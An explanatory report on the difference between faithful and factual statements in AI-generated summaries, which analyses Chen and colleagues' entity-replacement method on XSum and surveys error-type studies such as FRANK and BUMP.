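# Why correct names and numbers do not make a summary faithful: true but unsupported statements in AI summaries

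## What is the difference between a faithful summary and a true one?

Automatic summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the document. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, which tend to read better but can contain information that has no basis in the document. Names, dates and figures are an obvious place to check for this. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a program that looks for unsupported names and numbers in a finished summary and replaces them with others from the document. They suspected that correcting these would still not make a summary faithful, and that a full solution would need commonsense reasoning and outside knowledge. Judging whether they were right requires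 a clear definition of "faithful", which people easily confuse with "true".

### How a program writes a summary

Researchers trained most abstractive summarisers of around 2020 specifically for summarisation, using pairs of a document (the source) and a summary written by a person (the reference summary). The model learned to predict the reference summary from the source word by word, as training made each correct next word more probable. Given a new document, it then built a summary from words it rated as likely. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this objective rewards matching the reference summary, whether or not the source supports it.

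A general language model can summarise without being trained on such pairs. Its developers train it on a vast amount of varied text, and a user asks for a summary in a prompt. One early prompt was just the document followed by "TL;DR". More recently, in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 and two other models to stick to the passage provided and write a concise summary of its core information. Such an instruction does not erase what the model learned about the world in training, so a sentence in the summary can still draw on the passage, that knowledge, or both.

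### Two questions about one sentence

Take this invented news item as the source:

> The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday after staff walked out over pay. The operator hopes to reopen it on Thursday. The tower first opened to visitors in 1899.

Suppose the strike happened as reported. The item's last sentence contains an error, though, because the tower opened in 1889. The item may or may not support a given sentence in a summary, and that sentence may be true or false. All four combinations are possible.

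| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower." | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." |
| **The source does not support it** | "A pay dispute has closed a tower in Paris." | "A pay dispute has closed a tower in Lyon." |

A statement is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true in the world. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing support by putting "According to the source" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. The sentence about 1899 is false but passes this test, because the Eiffel Tower opened that year according to the news item. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and suggest a separate measure for the quality of the source.

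The sentence about Paris, by contrast, is true but unsupported. Someone who had never heard of the Eiffel Tower could not get "Paris" from those three sentences. An editor comparing the Paris sentence strictly with the item would reject it, even though a fact-checker would pass it.

### When a source supports a statement

A summary can be supported by its source without using the same words. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the "according to" test, although the reader has to calculate his age from the two dates.

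The technical name for this relation is *entailment*. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, use the standard definition: one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. That is a good deal looser than logical proof. Some current definitions are stricter. The instructions for a language-model judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) accept a claim only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails it, and tell the judge to choose "not faithful" when in doubt. (How much inference to allow is a dispute in its own right.)

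The document must support what a sentence means in the summary, so even a sentence copied word for word can be unfaithful. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) gives the example of a copied sentence containing the word "that". In the document, "that" refers to a remark about people leaving their trash. The summary omits the remark, so "that" now refers to something else.

Ding and colleagues have a compact notation for all this. D is the source document, s is a statement in the summary, and E is outside knowledge, meaning facts about the world that the source does not give. Knowledge of the language itself does not belong to E, since nobody could read D without it. The two relations that matter are then:

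- **D entails s.** The source supports the statement without help, so the statement is faithful.
- **D and E together entail s.** If D does not entail s alone, the statement needs help from outside knowledge.

In the example, D contains the statement that the Eiffel Tower has closed, and E contains the fact that it is in Paris. Together they entail that a tower in Paris has closed, but neither does alone. Bentivogli and colleagues would let a reader use some background knowledge when judging entailment. From here on, "D entails s" means that D entails s without E.

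A *true but unsupported statement* is a true statement s that D does not entail. The sentence about Paris is one example. Two other kinds of statement also qualify, though they fit the notation less neatly.

A statement can be true but unrelated to the source. "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in the Alps" is true, but it would be bizarre in a summary of a strike report. The source and background knowledge together entail it, but only because background knowledge entails it alone. Bentivogli and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the source and background knowledge together entail the statement, and that background knowledge alone does not. Without the second requirement, a checker with access to an encyclopaedia could approve any statement the encyclopaedia supports.

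The other is a true statement that corrects the source, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." Here D and E contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so D and E together would also entail that the tower is in Lyon. Ding and colleagues therefore assume that D and E do not conflict. When they do, the checker has to judge whether s is true separately from whether the source supports it.

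Nobody has a complete E, either. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled unsupported names and numbers by hand, looking for evidence in places like Wikipedia and Google Search. They marked an item as non-factual if they found nothing for or against it, so they presumably marked some true items as non-factual.

### Intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and entities

Maynez and colleagues also sort unfaithful statements by where their material comes from. An *intrinsic error* misuses material found in the source. An *extrinsic error* adds material that is neither in the source nor inferable from it. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article but the model combined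 them wrongly. Another model called Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error and also false. A third placed the election in 2016. That year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic error because the article does not give the year, and "error" here means only a lack of support.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms differently. It calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. This scheme often agrees with that of Maynez and colleagues, but not on "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", where the year is new material (extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues) that contradicts the source (intrinsic for Ji and colleagues). *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" in a third sense, for output with no grounding in the model's training data. The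 sections that follow classify errors by where the material came from, as Maynez and colleagues do.

An *entity* is a named person, place, organisation or date, and papers often group numbers and quantities with entities. Many true but unsupported statements involve an entity. Cao and colleagues give an example in which the source refers only to "Mr Juncker", but the machine summary opens with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The first name and title are correct, but neither appears in the source.

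A summary has *entity faithfulness* if the source supports every entity and number in it. Appearing in the source is not enough, because a figure there may belong to a different event from the one the summary describes. Chen and colleagues treat entity faithfulness as only one part of a summary's overall faithfulness, so every faithful summary has it, but a summary can have it and still be unfaithful. For example, "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower for good" gets its only name right, but nothing in the news item supports "for good".

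### The same words in conflicting senses

Research papers use other, conflicting names for these ideas, and "hallucination" is the most confusing. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any unsupported text, true or not. Many later papers on language models use it for fluent statements that are false. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher working on general question answering might not.

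The word "factual" is not much clearer, because researchers use it in two ways. Ji and colleagues note that Maynez and colleagues check facts against world knowledge, while others treat the source as the fact, so that "factual" means the same as "faithful". "Factual consistency" usually means consistency with the source, as it does in the methods that Cao and colleagues review under that name. If a source wrongly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899, a summary that repeats the date would count as factually consistent.

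Confusing faithfulness with truth affects measurements of hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each labelled by a person for factual correctness. They compared two criteria for automatic labelling. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond the short reference answers. Under the factual criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts those answers or is specific and untrue. A correct answer with a true extra detail therefore fails only the faithfulness criterion. Seven language models acted as judges, and in most pairings of judge and answering model, switching the judge's prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness brought its labels closer to the human ones. These question-answering tests were meant to measure truth,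 but Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. Two published hallucination rates may differ partly because the studies define hallucination differently, a point that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes about benchmarks in general.

In this report, "faithful" means supported by the source, and "factual" means true in the world. Maynez et al. and Cao et al. call a true but unsupported statement a "factual hallucination".

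### XSum and its unusual reference summaries

A lot of the early evidence on true but unsupported statements comes from one dataset, XSum. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built it from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. They took the one-sentence introduction out of each article and used it as the reference summary. The rest of the article became the input, as *XL-Sum* (2021) describes.

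Journalists need not repeat in the body of an article what they have already said in its opening sentence. In an example from Narayan and colleagues, the reference summary reports that a man and a child died after a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining article starts with "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", where "the incident" refers to the removed opening sentence. A full name, a job title or a year can disappear from the input in the same way. As a result, XSum's reference summaries often contain true information that is missing from the article, as Maynez and colleagues found.

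Narayan and colleagues built XSum as a dataset on which copying sentences from the article would fail. About 36% of the words in its reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for similar datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail and 23% for one from the New York Times. Many of those new words will be harmless paraphrase, so the 36% is not an estimate of unsupported content. But a model trained on XSum still learns to imitate summaries written by people who knew more than the article contains.

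The usual scoring method can also reward unsupported facts. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a machine summary shares with human-written reference summaries. If a reference summary contains a fact that is missing from the article, a model that guesses the fact gains points. Chen and colleagues blamed this effect when their corrected summaries scored slightly lower than the originals.

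## What happens when unsupported names and numbers are replaced?

Chen and colleagues presented their method in June 2021 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It edits only the finished summary, so it works with any summariser. Among the summaries it changed, the share that experts judged faithful rose from about a quarter to about three fifths. But intrinsic errors, which had been rare, appeared in more than a quarter of the edited versions.

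### How the program edits a summary

The program first runs a named-entity recogniser on both the source and the summary. This standard tool marks the names, dates and quantities in a text and assigns each one a type. If the wording of an entity in the summary does not occur in the source, the program treats that entity as possibly unsupported.

Next, it collects entities of the same type from the source, so it can replace a suspect date only with another date, and a suspect person's name only with another person's name. Each substitution produces a new version of the summary, which Chen and colleagues call a contrast candidate. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a candidate usually reads as well as the original.

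The classifier then scores each candidate and the original summary against the source. The program keeps whichever version scores highest.

In one of their examples, the source is a BBC profile of Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general of the United Nations, and the summary dates his re-election to 2007. The General Assembly re-elected him on 21 June 2011, and the program correctly substituted that date.

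That choice was harder than it looks, because the BBC's *Profile* also mentions 13 June 1944 (Ban's birth), 1962 (a meeting with President Kennedy), 1996 (the end of an earlier secretary-general's tenure) and 1 January 2012. It should be easy to rule out 1944 as the year of the re-election. A classifier could much more easily replace the wrong date with 1 January 2012, which is also wrong but appears in the same sentence as the re-election, as the day the second term took effect.

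Chen and colleagues describe 2007 as a year that never appears in the source, but the profile on the BBC website has a sentence saying that Ban took over from Kofi Annan in 2007. (The United Nations' *Ban Ki-moon* page gives the exact day as 1 January.) If the copy in XSum has that sentence, the summariser attached a date from the source to the wrong event. That would be an intrinsic error, which a check for missing wording should not have flagged. If the copy lacks the sentence, the year probably came from what the model had learned about Ban in training, and the error would be extrinsic. In both cases, the model seems to have confused Ban's arrival with the re-election.

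### How the classifier learns to choose

The classifier is based on BART-base, the smaller version of a language model that Facebook researchers had trained to restore damaged text. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect summaries. To make each pair, they took a reference summary from XSum's training data in which every entity also occurs in the article, and swapped an entity for another of the same type from that article. The original summary served as the positive example and the altered one as the negative.

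For each pair, call the probability that the classifier gives to the positive summary being correct p⁺, and the probability it gives to the negative one p⁻. Training tries to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

- cross-entropy loss = −log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻)
- margin loss = max(0, p⁻ − p⁺ + γ)

The cross-entropy loss treats each summary separately, as a yes-or-no question, and is small when p⁺ is close to 1 and p⁻ is close to 0. The margin loss compares the two summaries. It is zero if the positive summary scores at least γ (gamma) higher than the negative one, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The comparison matters because the program uses only the ranking, so a correct candidate that scores 0.4 still ranks first if the others score 0.3.

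Suppose the classifier initially assigns p⁺ = 0.6 and p⁻ = 0.7, scoring the negative summary slightly higher than the positive one. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.51 + 1.20 = 1.71. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0, so the margin loss is 0.1. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.2, the cross-entropy loss falls to 0.33 and the margin loss to zero. The margin loss vanishes as soon as the positive summary scores higher, because γ is 0. After that, only the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the scores apart.

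This is a sensible way to get a lot of training data with little effort, but the artificial errors are easier to correct than real ones. Chen and colleagues kept only reference summaries whose entities occur in the article, so the right entity is always available in training. The classifier learns to pick the best-fitting name or number from several in the source. When a summariser has added something from memory, there may be no right answer among the candidates, and the classifier sees few such cases in training.

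The negatives also differ from the positives only in their entities, so this training does not teach the classifier to penalise an unsupported verb or an invented cause. The classifier may even learn to tolerate them, because an XSum reference summary whose names are all supported by the article would count as a positive example even if it contained another claim that the article does not support.

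### The results on XSum

The program changed 13.3% of the summaries in the XSum test set, or about 1,500 of 11,334. Experts then judged 95 of the changed summaries against their unedited versions.

| Experts' judgement | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% (16–33%) | 59.5% (49–69%) |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% (62–80%) | 9.2% (5–17%) |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% (0–7%) | 29.1% (21–39%) |

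The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for a sample of 95, calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. They are wide enough that the true share of faithful summaries after editing could plausibly be a half or two thirds. But the "before" and "after" ranges do not overlap in any row, so luck in the choice of 95 summaries is unlikely to explain any of the three changes.

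Over the whole test set the improvement is much smaller, because the other 86.7% of summaries stayed exactly as they were. The share of faithful summaries rose by about

0.133 × (59.5 − 23.8) = 4.7 percentage points,

or some 540 summaries out of 11,334. If one treats the "before" and "after" judgements as independent samples, the uncertainty in the 95 summaries makes anything from about 3 to 6.5 points plausible. The same calculation gives a fall of 8.3 points in extrinsic errors and a rise of 3.6 points in intrinsic ones.

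Editing those 1,500 summaries perfectly would have added only about 10 points, because nearly a quarter of them were already faithful. The program achieved a little under half of that gain, and it edited few of the summaries overall. A rough guide to how many needed editing comes from Maynez and colleagues, who found unsupported material in at least 73% of the summaries from each of four earlier models.

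### Why intrinsic errors rose

The rise in intrinsic errors follows largely from how the method works. Every replacement comes from the source, so a wrong one misuses source material, which is the definition of an intrinsic error. The program can hardly create extrinsic errors at all. A fall in extrinsic errors alone is therefore weak evidence of success, because replacing each suspect name with a random name from the source would also reduce them.

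After the swap, extrinsic errors fell by 62.5 points across the same 95 summaries, while faithful summaries rose by 35.7 points and intrinsic errors by 27.4. These net figures suggest that for every four summaries the program repaired, it left roughly three with an intrinsic error in place of an extrinsic one.

Some of those intrinsic errors may have been present before editing. In each column of the table, the three shares add up to slightly less than 100%, which suggests that each summary received a single label. A summary with one error of each kind could then have counted as extrinsic before editing and as intrinsic afterwards, once the program had removed the extrinsic error. In the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, 12% to 15% of the summaries with an extrinsic error also had an intrinsic one, depending on the model. If the same held here, this effect could explain up to about ten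 of the 27 points. The rest would have to come from bad swaps, because the program changes only entities.

One of these bad swaps concerned Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, who died in June 2017 at the age of 87. The summariser gave that age, but the article didn't, so the program replaced it with 39. According to the German broadcaster DW, Kohl was 39 when he became premier of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate in 1969, which is presumably why the article contained that number.

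The edit replaced a true but unsupported statement with a false one that the source does not support either, making the summary less accurate and no more faithful. Yet the edit would count as a success in a tally of extrinsic errors. The new statement is also absurd, because a person who died in 2017 at 39 would have been four or five years old when Kohl became chancellor in 1982.

The source supported no age at death, so the faithful edit would have been to delete the number, which a program that only replaces cannot do. Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues later trained an editor to remove unsupported entities and leave a shorter, well-formed sentence (*Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, 2022). *FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes both deletion and a more cautious form of replacement, in which the substitute may contain only words already in the suspect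 entity. Under that rule, "Jean-Claude Juncker" can become "Juncker", but 87 cannot become 39. Deletion can make a sentence ungrammatical by removing its subject.

### When the original summary was right

The table shows that 23.8% of the summaries the program changed were already faithful. In each of them, the program had flagged an entity as suspect when nothing was wrong.

In another example from Chen and colleagues, a summary referred to three fugitives. The article did not use the number, although a reader could infer it, and the program changed "three" to "two". For instance, an article supports "three fugitives" without using the word "three" if it reports that police have caught two escaped prisoners and are still looking for another.

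The detector compares wording, while faithfulness depends on meaning. This mismatch especially affects numbers, because people who summarise often count or subtract to get figures the article doesn't state. George Harrison's age in the last section would look suspect for the same reason. The problem is milder for names, though an article can use an organisation's initials where the summary spells the name out. Adding rules does not necessarily help. *FactPEGASUS* reports that requiring an entity's type to match as well as its wording flagged some correct entities as unsupported.

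The number of faithful summaries that the program spoiled can be estimated only within limits from the published percentages. Let b be the percentage of the 95 changed summaries that were faithful before editing and unfaithful afterwards. The overall gain was 35.7 points, so the program must have repaired 35.7 + b percent. Only 23.8% were faithful before editing, so b cannot be more than 23.8, and the program repaired between 35.7% and 59.5% of the summaries it changed. If b is 0, it spoiled none, and some of its edits were harmless rewordings. If b is 23.8, it spoiled every faithful summary it changed, but also repaired more of the unfaithful ones. The true value is probably in between. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the program, since a newspaper might accept a tool that misses errors but refuse one that adds them to correct copy.

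### How many errors involve names and numbers

Chen and colleagues also found that between 57% and 80% of errors, depending on the summariser, were in entities and quantities. This is a good reason to work on names and numbers first, but a program that corrected every such error would still leave between 20% and 43% of all errors.

Their detector's recall, the share of real errors that it flagged, was between 38% and 62%, depending on the summariser. Low recall is expected from a check on wording. If a summary attaches one politician's name to another's job, both the name and the job are in the article, so the check does not flag the error. The recogniser can also fail to mark an entity.

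These are shares of errors, so they don't directly show what share of summaries would become faithful. If ten summaries each have one wrong name and one wrong verb, correcting the names removes half of the errors but makes none of the summaries faithful. If instead five of the summaries have two wrong names each and the other five have two wrong verbs each, correcting the names still removes half of the errors, but it makes five summaries faithful.

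XSum summaries are short, which limits how many errors each can contain. The reference summaries average 23 words, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019). A summary of that length can still include a name, a date and a claim about what happened, and a mistake in any of them makes it unfaithful. A longer summary can contain more errors, so correcting only its names and numbers is less likely to make it faithful.

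### The argument that correct entities are not enough

The discussion in which Chen and colleagues make their larger claim has the heading "Entity Faithfulness ⊊ Summary Faithfulness". The symbol ⊊ means "is a proper subset of", that is, contained in something larger. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Summarisers, particularly those that have learned from a large amount of general text, sometimes add statements that are true but unsupported, as Maynez and colleagues found.
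2. These statements are unfaithful even though they are true.
3. Recognising them takes commonsense reasoning and knowledge of the world, which a check on names and numbers does not provide.
4. Therefore, ensuring that entities are faithful "would likely be insufficient" to make summaries faithful.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone. A true but unsupported statement is often a name or number, such as Kohl's age or the year of the London mayoral election. A program that achieved complete entity faithfulness would remove all of these. If all true additions were names or numbers, both premises would hold and correcting entities might still be enough.

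The argument also needs the premise that some unfaithful statements contain no unsupported entity. One example is the summary from the last section in which a pay dispute closes the Eiffel Tower "for good". The 20% to 43% of errors that fall outside names and numbers show that real summarisers regularly make such mistakes. With this premise, the conclusion follows whether the remaining errors are true or false.

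The word "likely" is then too cautious for the claim that correct entities do not guarantee a faithful summary, because a single counterexample proves it. The caution makes more sense for the practical claim that fixing entities would still leave a large share of summaries unfaithful. Whether it would depends on how errors are distributed across summaries, which Chen and colleagues did not measure directly.

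After editing, about 40% of the changed summaries were still unfaithful. Most of these had intrinsic errors, and many of those errors were bad swaps like Kohl's age, which left wrong names or numbers in the summaries. The experiment therefore shows that this program often fails to achieve entity faithfulness. It gives much less evidence about whether achieving it would be enough to make a summary faithful.

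A direct test would have human editors, rather than a program, correct or delete every unsupported name and number in a set of summaries and leave everything else alone. Other readers would then judge how many of the edited summaries were faithful. Without such a test, the practical claim is a reasonable inference from the share of errors that involve something other than entities, not from the experiment with the 95 summaries.

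The premise that a checker needs commonsense and outside knowledge to recognise errors also applies to names and numbers, the supposedly easy part of the problem. The program spoiled the sentence about the fugitives because it could not add, and it accepted 39 as the age of a dead former chancellor. These failures support Chen and colleagues' case for better reasoning, but they also mean that the work cannot be neatly divided into entities, which matching can handle, and everything else, which needs understanding.

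Using knowledge of the world can also cause errors. A checker that used Kohl's dates would have rejected 39, but it might then have approved 87, which is true but still unsupported.

### Which set contains the other

The heading with the subset symbol is misleading if one reads it as a statement about sets of summaries. For a given source, F is the set of all possible faithful summaries, and E is the set of all possible summaries with entity faithfulness. Every faithful summary is in E, but the one with "for good" is in E and not in F, so the correct relation is F ⊊ E.

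Read the same way, the heading would be E ⊊ F, which means that every summary with the right names and numbers is faithful. Chen and colleagues argue the opposite in the text below it. They presumably meant requirements rather than summaries. The requirements for entity faithfulness are only some of the requirements for a faithful summary, so the symbol is correct on that reading. The direction reverses because adding requirements leaves fewer summaries that meet them all.

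This argument assumes that we can tell when an entity is supported, which is not obvious because a source supports statements, and "the Eiffel Tower" on its own states nothing. A useful rule is to call something an entity error if changing or deleting only names and numbers would repair it. "The Eiffel Tower closed on Thursday" is then an entity error, since the news item gives Monday as the day of the closure. "Closed for good" is not, because no change of name or number would correct it. This rule is more useful than counting an entity as supported only when everything the summary states about it is supported. Under that broader rule, "for good" would be an entity error too, because it is part of a claim about the tower. So would almost every other error in a news summary, and the distinction between entity errors and other errors would be of little use.

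However, the program by Chen and colleagues does not have access to E. Its detector only checks whether each entity's wording appears somewhere in the source. Let M be the set of summaries that pass this check. The invented news item about the strike shows how the three sets differ. In it, the tower closes on Monday, may reopen on Thursday and first opened in 1899.

| Summary | Faithful (F) | Names and numbers supported (E) | Their wording occurs in the source (M) |
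|---|---|---|---|
| "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in the nineteenth century." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower for good." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The Eiffel Tower closed on Thursday." | No | No | Yes |
| "A pay dispute has closed a tower in Paris." | No | No | No |

The sentence about the nineteenth century is in F because a reader can work out the century from 1899, but it is not in M because the item never uses the phrase. The sentences with "for good" and "Thursday" are in M but not in F. So neither set contains the other, and the same is true of E and M.

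If a program could test for E, a failure would prove that the summary was unfaithful, though a pass would leave the question open. When a program tests for M, neither result settles whether the summary is faithful. Chen and colleagues' program still edits the summary after a failure, unless the classifier prefers the original, which is how it changed three fugitives to two.

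## Which errors remain when every name and number is right?

Fixing only names and numbers makes sense if most errors are wrong names and numbers. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, read the output of leading summarisers and observed that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors, while wrong negations and lapses of common sense were rarer. They give no figures for this, but it fits the later finding by Chen and colleagues that most errors were in entities and quantities. It also fits how summarisers worked at the time, since they mostly reworded single sentences or short passages, which tends to leave the verbs and logic of the original unchanged.

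One of their own examples fits less well. A CNN article reported that a 41-year-old woman could not yet face charges in Philadelphia, and that her quadriplegic son had spent days in the woods, according to police. The summary gave the woman's name and age correctly but called her a "quadriplegic man" left in the woods. Deleting the name and age would not fix the error, because the sentence would then claim that the son could not be extradited.

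### Seven errors that an entity check misses

This invented news item has enough in it to show the main types:

> Hillcrest Hospital tested a bed alarm on one ward for 12 weeks. Falls dropped among patients over 80. Ruth Bell, who ran the trial, said the alarm may have helped. Ana Cruz, the hospital's director, has not approved it for other wards and wants a longer trial. Two nurses complained privately to a manager about false alarms. After the trial, the ward hired more staff.

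| Type of error | Unfaithful summary sentence | What the item supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation or action | "Hillcrest Hospital invented a bed alarm." | The hospital tested one. |
| Swapped roles | "A manager complained to two nurses about false alarms." | The nurses complained to the manager. |
| Wrong circumstance | "Two nurses complained publicly about false alarms." | They complained privately. |
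| Wrong reference of a pronoun | "Ruth Bell ran the trial. She now wants a longer one." | Cruz wants a longer one. |
| False causal or temporal link | "The ward hired more staff because of the false alarms." | The item gives no reason for the hiring. |
| Lost negation or hedge | "Ruth Bell said the alarm had helped." | She said it may have helped. |
| Widened scope | "Falls dropped among hospital patients." | Falls dropped among patients over 80 on one ward. |

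Every name and number in the middle column also occurs in the item, so the detector that Chen and colleagues used would pass all seven sentences. A perfect entity check would pass them too, because none of the names or numbers is wrong.

Some of these errors are harder to tell apart from entity errors. "Ana Cruz ran the trial and Ruth Bell wants a longer one" also swaps two roles, but exchanging the names would fix it, so it is an entity error under the rule from the last section. A wrong circumstance is an entity error too if it is a date or a named place.

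Changing one or two words can remove a hedge. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), the original sentence says that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in domestic box-office takings, and the altered one says that 2023 "reached" it. The year and the sum are correct, but the altered sentence presents a forecast as a result.

Recent classification schemes have separate categories for errors that can occur even when every name and number is right. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a language model to look for ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, including flipped negations, invented causes, dropped qualifiers and over-generalisations. Only two of the ten, entity swaps and numerical errors, are mainly about names and numbers. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well detectors find unsupported passages, has a category for plausible information in the wrong place, such as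 a claim with the wrong source, comparison or status.

### How often each type occurs in news summaries

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) provides the most detailed early error counts. FRANK contains 2,250 machine summaries of news articles. Three crowd workers read every summary sentence, decided whether the article supported it and, if not, chose the type of error. The summaries come from the datasets XSum, which has single-sentence summaries, and CNN/DM, which pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries of about three sentences.

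The table gives the share of each model's summaries that had an error, and the share of those faulty summaries that had each type of error. One summary can have several types. The table leaves out grammatical errors and a small "other" category.

| Summariser | Faulty | Subject or object | Relation or action | Circumstance | Reference | Link | Not in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (CNN/DM) | 74.8% | 46% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 14% |
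| Pointer-generator (CNN/DM) | 26.5% | 46% | 4% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% |
| Bottom-Up (CNN/DM) | 62.6% | 56% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| BERTSum (CNN/DM) | 27.2% | 37% | 10% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 13% |
| BART (CNN/DM) | 23.8% | 25% | 4% | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% |
| Pointer-generator (XSum) | 96.9% | 28% | 16% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 34% |
| TConvS2S (XSum) | 89.8% | 24% | 10% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| TranS2S (XSum) | 96.9% | 32% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
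| BERTS2S (XSum) | 83.7% | 25% | 10% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

The third column, which Pagnoni and colleagues call "entity error", covers more than wrong names and numbers. It includes any wrong subject or object of a verb, including swapped roles, so "A manager complained to two nurses" would count. The share of errors in names alone must therefore be lower than the share in that column.

The errors differ between the two datasets mostly because the summaries take different forms. XSum's one-sentence summaries have almost no room for a pronoun that points back to an earlier sentence, or for a false link between two statements. Their most common problem is material missing from the article, as one would expect from models trained on reference summaries with the same flaw. On CNN/DM, wrong references are the most common error type in the table for BART and the second most common for the other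 four models.

Wrong references may be more frequent than this. When two workers marked a wrong reference and the third disagreed, the third said there was no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that someone who has just read the article easily supplies the missing person without noticing that the summary never mentions them. Workers agreed only moderately on error types in general.

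In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) labelled a smaller sample of the same two datasets themselves. They separate errors in names, quantities and dates from errors about events, which include putting the right name in the wrong role. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. On CNN/DM, only 14% of the sampled summaries had an error. Most of those were intrinsic errors about events, typically because the model had shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

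Pagnoni and colleagues found that entity errors were the most common type on CNN/DM, while Goyal and Durrett found that event errors were. Much of this disagreement is probably about labels, since a correct name in the wrong role is an entity error in one scheme and an event error in the other. The sentence about the boys is awkward to label in both schemes, because deleting the place name would repair it. Labels cannot explain everything, though, because *CLIFF* (2021) found mostly extrinsic errors on both CNN/DM and XSum, in summaries by BART and PEGASUS, a similar model, whereas Goyal and Durrett found that extrinsic errors were rare on CNN/DM.

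Conversations give a summariser more chances to confuse who did what to whom, because the facts are scattered over many short turns by different speakers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, checked four models' summaries of 150 chat dialogues and found errors in 36% to 50% of them, depending on the model. The most common error was a wrong subject or object.

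### Which types are hardest to detect

How often the remaining errors occur matters less if a program can catch them easily. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 693 pairs of summaries that differ in a single error. For each pair, a person took a reference summary from CNN/DM and introduced one of seven types of error with as small an edit as possible. Twelve scoring methods then rated each summary against its article. Some were verifiers, programs built to judge whether a source supports a statement, and others were general measures of summary quality.

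These seven types differ slightly from the seven in the table about the hospital. Ma and colleagues split each of three types, wrong subjects and objects, wrong predicates (relations or actions) and wrong circumstances, into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and add wrong references as the seventh. The numbers below are for the three methods with the best overall results. Each is the chance, in percent, that the method scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing would give 50.

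| Type of error | QAFactEval | Q² | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or object, intrinsic | 77.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| Subject or object, extrinsic | 78.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Predicate, intrinsic | 66.7 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 73.5 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 71.3 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | 73.9 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Reference | 58.2 | 57.0 | 60.8 |

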